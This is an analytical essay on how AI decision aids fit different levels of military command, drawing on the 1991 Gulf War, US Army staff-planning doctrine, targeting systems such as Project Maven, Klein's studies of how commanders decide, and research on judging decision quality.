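# Human-machine teaming in military command: how decision quality changes with the level of command

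## Who decides what at each level of command, and where does AI come in?

In human-machine teaming in military command, people and software share the work of reaching a decision, and a person remains responsible for it. The software may pick out vehicles in drone footage, estimate which of several attacks is most likely to succeed, or draft an order for an officer to correct. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that armed forces have used computers for some of this work for decades. The newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following fixed rules. They include large language models, which are trained on text and write answers, summaries and plans on request.

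The people who use AI aids in military command do very different jobs. A head of government deciding on war may have months, the help of several ministries and the option of not fighting, while a captain whose tanks have just met the enemy has seconds. The same aid is unlikely to improve both decisions equally, but no known study compares one AI aid across levels of command. Claims about how the effect of AI varies by level are therefore inferred from separate studies of different jobs.

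### One campaign from the top down

A level of command, which soldiers call an echelon, is the position of a headquarters or leader in the chain from national leadership to small units. The war over Kuwait in 1990 and 1991 illustrates most of this chain.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. In Washington, President George H. W. Bush and his advisers set the aim of a war (getting Iraqi forces out of Kuwait) and decided whether to fight it, with which allies, and when to stop. They had months to deliberate, and Bush could draw on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intelligence agencies and the diplomatic service. In November he ordered a second large wave of troops to the Gulf, which made an offensive possible. The air campaign began in mid-January 1991 and the main ground attack on 24 February. Bush halted the fighting after about 100 hours of ground combat.

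General Norman Schwarzkopf ran the theatre, the whole region where the war took place, from US Central Command. Bush had given him an aim and forces, and Schwarzkopf had to work out how to achieve that aim with those forces. With a staff of hundreds and several months to plan, he settled on a long air campaign followed by a wide sweep through the desert west of Kuwait.

VII Corps, under Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, carried out the heaviest part of that sweep. A corps contains several divisions, each made up of several brigades. Franks also had a large staff, but he planned in terms of days. His planners had drafted several contingency plans for fighting the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped troops. Once the attack was under way, he chose one and turned the corps ninety degrees to the east.

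The 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, a brigade-sized scouting force under Colonel Don Holder, moved ahead of the corps. Holder had to find the Republican Guard and keep it in place until the heavier divisions arrived. He chose where each of his squadrons went and how hard it pressed, working on a timescale of hours and with a much smaller staff than the corps commander had.

The battalion is the level below the brigade, and is called a "battlegroup" when it mixes tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers. A Western battlegroup has 600 to 1,200 troops, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. Its commander has around twenty years' service and a staff of ten to fifteen, who work on folding tables with power from vehicles and generators. The commander sets the intent for each mission, chooses among the plans the staff develops, and then traditionally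 goes forward to direct the fight in person.

Captain H. R. McMaster was at the bottom of this chain. He led Eagle Troop, a cavalry unit the size of a company. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, his tanks ran into dug-in Iraqi armour near a map line called 73 Easting. He had no planning staff and was under orders not to advance beyond a set limit. He attacked at once and drove past the limit because stopping would have given the Iraqis time to recover. The main fight was over in 23 minutes. American officers can depart from the letter of an order under mission command, which means that commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them choose how.

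### The level of a headquarters and the kind of decision

Strategic decisions are about whether to fight a war and for what aims. Operational decisions are about the campaigns that link fighting to those aims, and tactical decisions are about individual fights and strikes. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), strategic and operational decisions give tactical action its context, and without that context battles become disconnected and unfocused. The Army issued a newer edition in March 2025 (Maxwell, 2025, *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*).

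In the 1991 war, Bush mostly made strategic decisions, Schwarzkopf and Franks operational ones, and Holder and McMaster tactical ones, but matching decisions to rank in this way is sometimes badly wrong. The U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment*, an article on military supply, describes the levels of warfare as conceptual, with no fixed boundaries. For example, on 13 February American aircraft bombed a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering there. Afterwards Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, took over the approval of strikes on central Baghdad, which meant he was making tactical decisions for strategic reasons.

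A corps commander who approves a single strike is doing the same. The distinction matters when judging AI because a corps headquarters may use one program to nominate targets and another to help plan next week's advance. If the first works well, the corps has still learned very little about whether the second will.

### What a staff does with an order

Before a commander above company level makes a decision, the staff has usually turned the order from above into a small number of options. The staff are the officers who gather information, draft plans and prepare choices. In the US Army, they follow the military decision-making process, which the *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides into seven steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action, analyzing them, comparing them, approving one, and writing and issuing orders. Staffs usually take the steps in sequence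 and go back when they learn something new.

Mission analysis establishes what the order requires. In an older brigade-level manual appendix, *Decision Making*, the brigade commander begins with the mission and intent of the headquarters two levels up. The staff then lists the order's stated and implied tasks and the limits on what the unit may do, and restates the mission in its own words. Much of this work is figuring out what the facts imply. In a worked example from the U.S. Army guide, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough to manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The staff therefore asks higher headquarters for 400,000 gallons more and draws a line beyond which the brigade will not advance, in case the fuel does not arrive.

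Next the staff develops courses of action, each a complete candidate plan. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires, among other things, that the plans differ from one another and that each cover all the tasks. This rules out the old practice of giving the commander one real plan and two that aren't meant to be chosen.

The staff then war-games each plan by playing it through against an officer who acts as the enemy. In the Marine process, this step produces refined estimates from each staff section, along with "branches", which are variations in case events go differently, and "sequels", which are plans for what comes after. Franks's turn to the east came from this kind of preparation. Finally, the staff compares the remaining plans against set criteria, often in a scoring table, and the commander approves one, changes one or sends the staff back to work.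 The U.S. Army guide ranks the decisions above the procedure for reaching them.

The time available limits how much of this a headquarters can do. Under a rule in the same guide, a commander should use no more than a third of the available time for planning and leave the rest to subordinate units. The rule applies again at each level, so planning time shrinks down the chain. Suppose a corps receives an order 81 hours before an attack, and each headquarters takes exactly a third of the time it has. The corps plans for 27 hours, the division for 18, the brigade for 12, the battalion for 8 and the company commander for a little over 5. In general, with *T* hours in all, the *n*th headquarters in the chain plans for (1/3)(2/3)^(*n*−1) × *T* hours.

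In practice, higher headquarters ease the time pressure by sending warning orders early so that several levels can plan in parallel, but the pressure is still severe. By the guide's rule of thumb, developing courses of action takes 15 to 20 per cent of planning time, which in this example gives the corps staff 4 to 5.5 hours and the battalion staff 72 to 96 minutes. When even that is too long, commanders shorten the process or switch to a faster one that the Army keeps for decisions during a fight.

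Planners are scarce as well. *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) describes battalion planners as often young and inexperienced, working under senior staff officers who have seldom led a staff through the planning process. Division staffs follow the same process but struggle to fill their planning cells, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a handbook on large-scale combat. Software that drafts plans should therefore save proportionally the most effort at the lower headquarters, where staffs have the least time and experience, but the officers there are also the least able to notice a bad draft.

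### Decision support and human-machine teaming

A decision support system is software that gathers information, analyses it or recommends an action, and leaves the choice to a person. Such systems are much older than modern AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and anyone can check the formula. A system that has learned from data can handle messier material, such as hours of video, but even specialists may struggle to trace how it produced its output.

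The same review sorts these systems by what they produce. Descriptive systems collect and present data, predictive systems estimate what is likely to happen, and prescriptive systems recommend what to do. None of these functions makes a system an autonomous weapon, which selects targets and applies force without further human intervention once a person has activated it.

How far a support system leaves the choice to a person is disputed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that such software structures the decision before the human enters it. An officer who picks from a ranked list has made a choice, but the system has already determined which options are on the list and in what order. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when some uses appear to weaken it. But human staffs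 have always filtered what commanders see, and a commander who receives three courses of action never sees the ones the staff rejected. Software adds speed and volume, and nobody can question its reasoning as they could a staff officer's.

Such systems are part of a wider arrangement called human-machine teaming. In a concept note that the UK Government published in May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle place decisions on a continuum from human-only to fully autonomous. In the middle, people supply the context, goals and constraints, while machines process data, find patterns and generate recommendations. Walker and Smeddle expect machines to do better at fast, repetitive and deductive work, and people to do better at improvising and at judgement under uncertainty.

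In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, Peter Layton treats the balance between people and software as something designers can and should choose, giving more weight to one or the other depending on the decision. A team can include more than one officer and one machine. In targeting, several analysts and several systems may each handle a step before the commander sees anything.

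### The four functions that software can take over

A model from engineering psychology helps to say exactly which part of a decision a given system does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine a high degree in one function with a low degree in another. (The "levels" of the title are degrees of automation and have nothing to do with levels of command.)

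Project Maven is an example of the first function, because software that flags a truck in a video feed gathers information without interpreting it. The US Department of Defense set up Maven in April 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, which analysts had until then reviewed by eye. The video amounted to more than four million hours by 2019. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that by the end of 2017 Maven was supporting intelligence units in operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

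The same paper describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency program used for analysis. It reportedly processed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network, looked for patterns in people's travel and contacts, and scored each person on how closely they resembled a courier for a terrorist group. Such a score is an inference, and a person with an unusual but innocent routine could get a high one.

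Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case of the third function. An analyst picks a target, and the system proposes pairings of aircraft and munitions that minimise the risk to civilians and friendly forces. Then the target prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the greater harm against the chance that the target escapes.

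Software that performs the fourth function, carrying out the action, goes beyond decision support. For example, in its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on warships fires at incoming missiles without a further order.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear in practice than in the scheme. A list of suspects sorted by score is formally analysis, but when time is short, the top of the list looks much like a recommendation. Parasuraman and his co-authors also worried that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them, and that it can create new coordination work. They wanted designers to judge a system first by its effect on human performance, and then by its reliability and the consequences of acting on its errors. Those consequences depend on the level of command, because a wrong answer affects a company commander and a president differently. The model does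 not deal with command levels, so applying it to them is an inference.

### What is in use, and at which level

Most publicly known military AI is used for operational and tactical decisions. Nadibaidze and colleagues, whose review covers the period up to September 2024, found few details about any use of AI at the strategic level. The table combines their review with two later accounts.

| Use | System | Level of decision | Standing |
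|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Project Maven (United States) | Operational and tactical | In service since 2017, per Nadibaidze and colleagues |
| Targeting | Lavender (Israel), which identifies people with suspected links to Hamas | Operational and tactical | Reported use in Gaza, per RUSI |
| Battlefield awareness | Delta (Ukraine), which merges information from many sources | Operational and tactical | Increasingly wide use from 2023, per RUSI |
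| Planning aids | Simulation, war-gaming and analysis of courses of action | Strategic and operational | Possible uses, with few details public in 2024, per Nadibaidze and colleagues |
| Large language models | Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System | Operational and tactical, through Maven | Reported integration, per Rosen and Anderson-Samways |

These entries have different dates, and none establishes what units have in late 2026. The memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways is the most recent, since it mentions the use of decision support systems in American operations in Iran, but it is undated, and suppliers can replace the language model inside a larger product. Secrecy also makes the record uneven. Journalists can learn about a targeting program from the soldiers who run it and the places it helps to strike, but a model that advised a defence minister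 would be much harder for them to discover. The strategic row may be empty because AI is little used at that level or because little of its use is disclosed.

Commanders' interest in AI is strongest at the operational level, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, because officers there must combine a great deal of information quickly before making life-and-death decisions. Commanders at lower levels have understandable reasons to want AI too, but the equipment is harder to supply. The article on The Cove describes a hypothetical AI agent called "Niner+", which no army has fielded. It would train beside a battlegroup commander for years, check the commander's draft intent against orders from above, and war-game each course of action tens of thousands of times. According to the article, the computing hardware and batteries have to fit into an armoured vehicle, and if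 the agent runs on a server in the rear instead, the enemy can use the radio link to locate the commander.

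## Why do options narrow at lower levels?

How much an aid like the hypothetical Niner+ could help a battlegroup commander depends partly on how many real options the commander has. By the time an order reaches the battlegroup, the corps, division and brigade above it have each made choices that limit what it can do.

The claim that commanders have fewer options at lower levels can mean different things. Decision latitude is the range of choices that orders, law, resources and time leave open to a commander. It may be small because orders or law forbid most courses of action, or because the unit physically cannot carry them out. A commander may also have plenty of latitude but think of only one course of action before it is too late to act.

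One of these limits often applies without the others. Captain McMaster's orders at 73 Easting forbade him to go past a set line, but his tanks could drive past it, and they did. A company without fuel may have permission to advance but be unable to move. A dry stream bed may give a company a lawful, workable route behind the enemy, but the company won't use it if its commander never notices it. A superior can lift a restriction and a supply column can bring fuel, but a planning aid can help only with the last problem, by pointing out the route.

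### How each order shrinks the choice

Suppose an enemy army depends on one highway for its supplies, and a corps has orders to cut the highway within three days. The corps commander can advance along a northern, central or southern axis, and picks the southern one. The table traces that decision down to a single company. The kinds of limits it shows are common.

| Headquarters | What the order from above has fixed | What its commander still chooses |
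|---|---|---|
| Corps | Cut the highway within three days | Which of three axes to use, and which division leads |
| Division | The southern axis, an area 30 km wide, and most of the corps artillery for six hours | Which of two river crossings to seize, and which brigade attacks |
| Brigade | One crossing, by 06:00, with no rocket fire into the nearby town | Whether to attack from one side or two, and which battalion leads |
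| Battalion | The hill above the crossing, an area 3 km wide, and 20 minutes of artillery fire | Which company assaults and which supports it |
| Company | One track up the hill, a start at 05:10, and no fire at a farmhouse unless the enemy shoots from it | The formation, the pace and the position of each platoon |

Each order adds the same few kinds of limit. Boundaries are lines on the map that keep neighbouring units out of each other's way, and a unit normally needs its neighbour's agreement to cross one or fire over it. Timings keep the company off the hill while shells are still landing there. Allotted fires are the artillery, rocket and air strikes that a higher headquarters promises a unit. Rules of engagement set out when troops may use force and against what.

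The company's order forbids the second track up the hill, but the tanks could physically use it. They could not use the northern axis, even with permission. By the time the company attacks, the corps has moved its bridging equipment, ammunition and fuel south, so the company could not cross a northern river that morning. The corps commander's earlier choice now physically limits everyone below. It also limits the corps commander, who would need days to change axes, so options narrow as an operation goes on as well as from one level to the next.

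Higher commanders also decide how much firepower a unit gets. In 1991, according to an article in Small Wars Journal, the 197th Infantry Brigade received 28 sorties by attack aircraft, along with heavy artillery and rocket support, to seize one airfield from Iraqi forces. The brigade commander could decide how to use those sorties and ask for more, but someone above him decided how many he got. The same article describes the US VII Corps attack in July 1944, on a front of only 7,000 yards (6.4 km), with more than 1,000 bombers and fighter-bombers and 21 artillery battalions in support. The attacking units had far more firepower than usual, and presumably much less freedom to choose where to go.

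Commanders often cannot act on a late idea because an earlier plan has already given up what the idea requires. The U.S. Army's *Balancing Integration and Synchronization in Planning* stresses that planners must arrange early for aircraft and other assets that belong to headquarters above the division. A brigade commander who thinks of a better use for them the night before an attack may not get them, even if no one objects.

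Commanders accept these limits because more latitude can be worse. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on common planning failures, includes an observer's account of a British battlegroup on exercise. Its commander gave his companies a great deal of latitude, issuing an order that stated only his intent, with no detailed plan for how they would work together. Both tank companies attacked hard and within that intent, but on a wide front and without supporting each other, so the enemy defeated them one after the other and then destroyed the infantry that followed.

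### What planning costs in time

Planning time also shrinks at each lower level of command, even under the US Army's one-third rule. The rule exists because a headquarters that keeps refining its own plan uses time its subordinates need.

Suppose the corps in the example receives its order 48 hours before the attack, and each headquarters takes its full third:

- The corps plans for 16 hours and leaves 32.
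- The division plans for 10 hours 40 minutes and leaves 21 hours 20 minutes.
- The brigade plans for about 7 hours 7 minutes and leaves 14 hours 13 minutes.
- The battalion plans for about 4 hours 44 minutes and leaves 9 hours 29 minutes.

The company therefore has just under 9.5 hours, about a fifth of what the corps started with. If its commander also keeps only a third of that for planning, which is 3 hours 10 minutes, the other 6 hours 19 minutes have to cover the platoon leaders' planning, rehearsals, refuelling and the move to the start line.

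Real companies may get less time. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, writes that junior leaders may have one to two hours to plan when a higher headquarters changes its orders, whereas the exercises in their training courses allow four to eight. Companies may also get more time, because the calculation assumes that each headquarters waits for the one above to finish, and warning orders let them overlap. Brigadier General Ross Coffman (2018), in *The Major's Guide to Hurting Soldiers*, considers the rule suitable only for short-notice planning and suggests other proportions within a division. The 9.5 hours are thus a rough estimate for cases where an order comes late and everyone follows the rule.

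Lost time takes away options of every kind. If scouting the second track takes two hours, a company commander with three hours to plan barely has time to do it. Asking the battalion to move a boundary also takes time, because the battalion has to consult the neighbouring unit. And a commander in a hurry is less likely to come up with a second plan.

### What commanders think of in time

Gary Klein, an American psychologist, began studying this last problem with firefighters. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The US Army funded the work as part of its research on decision aids. Each officer described one difficult, non-routine incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over the incident along a timeline and looked for points where the officer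 could have acted differently.

The researchers found 156 decision points. Fewer than 12 per cent showed any evidence that the officer had compared options side by side. In more than 80 per cent, the officer had recognised the situation as a familiar type and taken the usual action for it.

Klein and his colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. The officer sizes up the situation, and recognising it brings to mind what is likely to happen next, which signs to watch and which action normally works. If there is any doubt and enough time, the officer imagines carrying out that action in this particular place. The officer goes ahead if it would work, tries to fix it if it has a flaw, and turns to the next most typical action only if the fix fails. The officer therefore considers options one at a time and stops at the first workable one, which may not be the best.

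This evidence consists of officers' memories of their own thinking. To avoid leading the officers, the interviewers asked first about deliberate comparison and explored other explanations only when they found none. But they had to infer many of the alternatives, because the officers rarely thought they were choosing between options. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, accepts that he cannot rule out unconscious comparison and puts the burden of proof on those who believe in it. That is reasonable, but it means the 12 per cent covers only the comparisons that officers noticed and remembered.

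Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, studied the same question in the command centres of AEGIS cruisers, American warships with advanced air-defence systems. They interviewed officers about air-defence incidents, most of them real encounters with potentially hostile forces, and examined 78 decisions. Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, reports that officers adopted a course of action without deliberately evaluating it in 78 per cent of the decisions, and evaluated it by imagining how it would play out in 18 per cent. They compared the strengths and weaknesses of different options in only 4 per cent, or about three decisions.

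The officers' harder task was often to work out what they were looking at. The researchers examined 103 attempts to identify what was going on in the same incidents. In 87 per cent, officers matched a contact's features to a known type. In 12 per cent, they built a story to fit the facts, for example that an aircraft on an erratic course was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier.

The navy had also limited officers' options in advance. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites an earlier analysis of ships' command teams, in which officers selected 94 per cent of their actions by recognising tactics that fitted the rules of engagement. Rules about what is permitted can therefore affect which actions officers consider, because an officer who has drilled a small set of approved responses is likely to think of those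 first.

Experts can often choose well while considering only one option. In a test that Klein describes in the 1997 report, 16 chess players thought aloud about four positions. Of the 64 moves they considered first, 41 were among those that grandmasters had judged playable, although only about one legal move in six met that standard. In another study, experts blundered about as often with six seconds a move as with more than two and a half minutes, while weaker players' blunder rate rose from 11 to 25 per cent when they had less time. However, commanders rarely have as complete a view of their situation as chess players have of the board.

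Klein's company did most of this research, and he was gathering support for his own model. But he also cites work by others, including a simulation in which electronic warfare technicians compared options in only two of 38 decisions.

### Level of command or experience?

None of this establishes that working at a lower level causes officers to think of fewer options. If it did, officers at higher levels should compare options more often, and the closest available evidence on that comes from forest firefighting.

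Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, studied 17 very experienced members of teams that directed thousands of firefighters at a large fire. The commanders compared options in 45 per cent of the 110 decisions studied, far more often than the city officers had. The share was 38 per cent for decisions within a commander's own job, such as where to cut a fire line, and 61 per cent for organisational decisions, which affected other sections of the team or outsiders such as landowners. The median decision took between five minutes and an hour, compared with about one minute at city fires.

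Level of command may partly explain this difference, but the two studies also coded decisions differently, and these commanders had more time and more people to satisfy than an officer at a burning house. One of Taynor and colleagues' cases helps separate level from time pressure, because a supervisor held the same position throughout but compared options only when he had time. He had 80 people on a steep slope when he received reports of smoke below them, and he at once ordered everyone down to a creek. Once there, he told the crews to clear brush, again without considering an alternative. Later, he spent several minutes weighing whether to stay there or move along the creek. After they had reached safety, he compared two routes back to camp, one down the creek and one up a ridge.

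Experience matters as well. Brezovic, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command*, rode with student tank platoon leaders on exercises at Fort Knox. These students were at the bottom of the chain of command, one level below a company. They deliberated over options in about half of 57 decisions, much more often than the veteran fire officers. They noticed much the same things as their instructors but often misjudged which were important. "Deliberated" may be a looser category than side-by-side comparison, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, this is the opposite of what we would expect if lower-level commanders simply considered fewer options.

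In his 1997 report, Klein expects people to compare options when they are new to the job, have ample time, must justify the choice to others, need to settle conflicts within a team or have to find the best answer instead of a workable one. Apart from inexperience, most of these conditions are probably more common in a large headquarters than in a tank. Comparison could therefore be more common at higher levels of command without the level itself being the cause. The increase might also be small, since Klein reports that recognition accounted for between 50 and 95 per cent of decisions across studies that included both platoon leaders and brigade-level planners.

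### What mission command gives back

Armed forces use mission command, the practice that let McMaster depart from the letter of his orders, to give back some of the freedom that orders take away. The practice began in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, distances and speeds had become too great for one headquarters to direct a whole battle. The article quotes John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist, who compared mission command to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's purpose and in return gets wide freedom over how to do it.

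In the example of the hill, the battalion might order the company to stop the enemy from directing artillery onto the crossing, without specifying a track. The company commander could then take the hill by either route, blind the enemy's observers with smoke or try to destroy them with fire from below. These plans are very different, and the original order had ruled out most of them. The new order allows more plans but gives the company no more tanks, shells or time, and its commander still cannot decide that the brigade should use the other crossing.

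How much latitude subordinates get back also depends on their experience. *MCDP 5*, the U.S. Marine Corps' manual on planning, says that less experienced subordinates may need detailed plans that call for less judgement, while experienced ones can have plans that leave them room to adapt. Two companies with the same task may therefore have quite different amounts of freedom.

*The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) objects to treating mission command as the normal way to command. Supporters of mission command argue that information degrades as it moves up the chain, so the people closest to the fighting should decide. Hill and Niemi reply that modern sensors and communications can carry much of that information to a distant headquarters, and that real understanding of a situation is scarce at every level. They argue that whoever understands the problem best and can still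 act in time should decide. In their account, strategic risk, complex problems and few operations favour central control, while the need for speed, poor communications and many simultaneous operations favour delegation.

Schwarzkopf's decision to personally approve strikes on central Baghdad fits this pattern, since another bombing like the one in Amiriyah could have damaged the whole war effort. AI that gives senior officers a fuller picture of the battle may increase their temptation to take control. If Hill and Niemi are right, an officer's latitude depends on the decision as well as on the level of command.

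### Counting options, and limits at the top

A small unit can also have thousands of ways to do one task. Suppose each of the company's three platoons can take up one of four firing positions, in one of two formations and at one of three speeds. Each platoon then has 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 possibilities, and the company has 24³ = 13,824 combinations, compared with the corps commander's three axes.

Comparing the company's 13,824 combinations with the corps commander's three axes is unfair, because each axis could also be split into thousands of detailed plans. Any count of options depends on how finely they are described. Most of the company's combinations would achieve nearly the same thing, and all of them end with an attempt to take the same hill. The corps commander's three axes could lead to different battles, fought by different divisions.

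Leaders at the top of the chain of command can have much less freedom than their rank suggests. In 1991 Bush commanded the most powerful armed forces in the world, but the UN Security Council had authorised force to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and he and his advisers expected the coalition to break up if it marched on Baghdad. The US Senate had approved the war by only 52 votes to 47. His earlier decisions limited him too, because he had sent about half a million troops to the Gulf and could not keep them there indefinitely.

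Unlike a company commander, though, Bush had months to change some of these limits. His administration negotiated for the Security Council resolution and lobbied Congress for approval. A captain with three hours can perhaps get a boundary moved. So a strategic leader's permission may be narrow at the start of a crisis, but it is often negotiable in a way that a captain's orders are not.

Higher levels of command do not always have more time. A president who receives warning of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to respond, while a company that has held the same trench for a month can spend weeks planning a raid. Neither case fits the one-third rule, which describes orders passing down the chain of command towards a fixed deadline.

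### What survives

The strongest remaining claim is that commanders at lower levels have a narrower range of results to choose between. As long as each headquarters obeys the one above, the company's plans all serve the battalion's choice of hill, which serves the brigade's attack on one crossing on one axis. Mission command gives each level more choice of methods but does not change the purpose. This narrowing follows from the way orders nest, so it does not depend on the interview studies. It can stop when a subordinate disobeys or a higher headquarters changes its orders.

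Lower levels of command also have less time in planned operations with a fixed start, although warning orders partly offset this. They usually face tighter physical limits too, because higher headquarters allocate the guns, aircraft and fuel, but a unit in the main attack may receive more of these than it has ever had.

The claim that lower-level commanders think of fewer options is much weaker. In these studies, how often people compared options seems to depend on their experience, the time available and the kind of problem. A planning aid might therefore show a tired captain a second route up the hill, or offer a veteran nothing new. How much either would improve the decision is a separate question.

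## What makes a command decision good, and how much can better analysis add?

We need a way to judge decisions separately from their results before we can say whether a second route up the hill would improve the captain's decision. Decision quality is how well someone chose, given what they could have known at the time. The outcome depends on that choice and on the enemy, the weather and luck.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes, and the reverse

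On the night of 24 April 1980, American commandos landed in the Iranian desert on a mission to free the hostages from the US embassy in Tehran. Planners had decided that the force needed at least six working helicopters to go on. Eight set out, but only five were still usable at the landing site. Colonel Charles Beckwith, who led the assault force, recommended calling off the mission, and President Jimmy Carter agreed. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft and eight servicemen died. People still argue about whether Carter should have ordered the rescue, but turning back was a good decision with a bad outcome. Five helicopters could not carry everyone the plan required, and a fatal collision on the ground was unlikely.

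In the opposite case, General Douglas MacArthur sent about 1,000 soldiers in February 1944 to land on Los Negros, an island north of New Guinea. Airmen had seen no sign of the Japanese there, but MacArthur's intelligence chief estimated a garrison of about 4,000, and scouts who went ashore shortly before the landing reported many enemy troops. The landing succeeded, partly because the Japanese commander expected an attack on the other side of the island. MacArthur did not know that, so he deserves no credit for it. The best defence of his decision is that he had reinforcements ready and could have withdrawn the force.

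People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. They tend to rate the same decision as better when it turns out well, which is called outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles, along with how each turned out. When the outcome was good, the students rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent.

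The students also understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had. If we don't know what a commander knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect carelessness, but the students had no such reason to judge the choice by its outcome. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, found the effect again.

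Outcome bias can mislead an army that is testing an AI aid. If the aid recommends a plan with an 80 per cent chance of working, and every alternative has a 50 per cent chance, the plan still fails one time in five. A headquarters would be wrong to drop the aid after one such failure, or to keep a poor aid after one lucky success. It can avoid these mistakes by judging the aid over many decisions, which is much easier at some levels of command than at others.

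### Yardsticks for different levels

Evaluators can measure more about tactical decisions than about decisions at higher levels. They can time how long a crew took to decide, check whether it identified a contact correctly, and count the losses on each side. Simulators also let them repeat the same situation with different crews. In the Australian defence study *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams* (2003), for example, teams had 20 minutes to plan before each session of a computer wargame called Janus. Researchers filmed the planning, scored the teams' behaviour with checklists, and checked whether the scores were related to a measure of performance in the game.

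Tests need many trials because chance hides all but the largest improvements in a small sample. Suppose crews identify 70 per cent of contacts correctly on their own and 80 per cent with an aid. By the usual statistical standards, a test would need nearly 300 identifications with the aid and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A simulator can provide that many in days.

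Experts do not agree on what makes a tactical decision good, according to Thunholm (2000), in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*. Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and psychologist, describes two views he takes from an earlier writer, Hitchins. On one view, a good decision uses all the available information and follows logically from it. On the other, a good decision is bold, fast and hard to predict, so that the enemy has to react to it. Hitchins himself thought the most important thing was whether the decision inspired one's own troops and dismayed the enemy.

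For comparing methods of planning, Thunholm settled on six criteria:

- how long the decision takes
- how clearly it states the goal
- whether the people involved find it credible, feasible and necessary
- how original it seems
- how well it coordinates different weapons and units
- how much it draws on past experience of war

He says he chose these by his own judgement. They can also conflict, since an original plan may be harder to coordinate and take longer to explain.

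A wargame avoids some of this argument by giving a single score, but the score depends on the rules the game's designers wrote. Thunholm points out that nobody has general knowledge of why one battalion defeats another, only speculative theories, so a plan that wins in the simulator has succeeded under one such theory. Speed and identification are safer measures because they depend less on a theory of who would win.

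Operational decisions are harder to score because a campaign involves thousands of people's choices and happens only once. A staff can war-game an advance repeatedly, but it cannot repeat the real advance with a different plan.

Strategic decisions are the hardest to score. They are rare, their consequences take years to appear, and people disagree about which consequences were good. One example is President George H. W. Bush's decision to halt the war against Iraq in 1991. The coalition had achieved its aim with few losses of its own, but critics soon pointed out that much of the Republican Guard had escaped and that Saddam Hussein was using his remaining forces to crush uprisings at home. After the American invasion in 2003 led to years of fighting in Iraq, many people viewed the same decision more favorably.

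Values also make decisions at the highest levels harder to judge. A company gets its aim from the battalion above it, so if the aim was to take a hill, an evaluator can check whether the company took it. National leaders choose the aim themselves, and two experts who agree on every fact about 1991 may still disagree about how much the fate of the Iraqi rebels should have counted.

### Process and outcome in international crises

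One way round these problems is to score how leaders made a decision and then check whether better methods were associated with better results. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) did this for American presidents in 19 crises between 1945 and 1975.

They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision making that Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann had proposed ten years earlier. The symptoms were considering too few alternatives, overlooking some of the goals at stake, ignoring the main risks of the preferred choice, searching poorly for information, interpreting it in a biased way, never reconsidering a rejected option, and not planning how to carry out the decision or what to do if it went wrong. Outside experts then rated how each crisis had affected vital US interests and the level of international conflict. The more symptoms a decision had, the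 worse its outcome tended to be on both measures.

*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) had similar results. It examined 31 cases from 1975 to 1993, with outcomes scored by 21 foreign policy experts. The structure of the group around the leader and the way the group handled information were both significantly related to outcomes, while features of the situation mattered very little. This weakens a rival explanation, that hard crises produce both sloppy deliberation and bad results.

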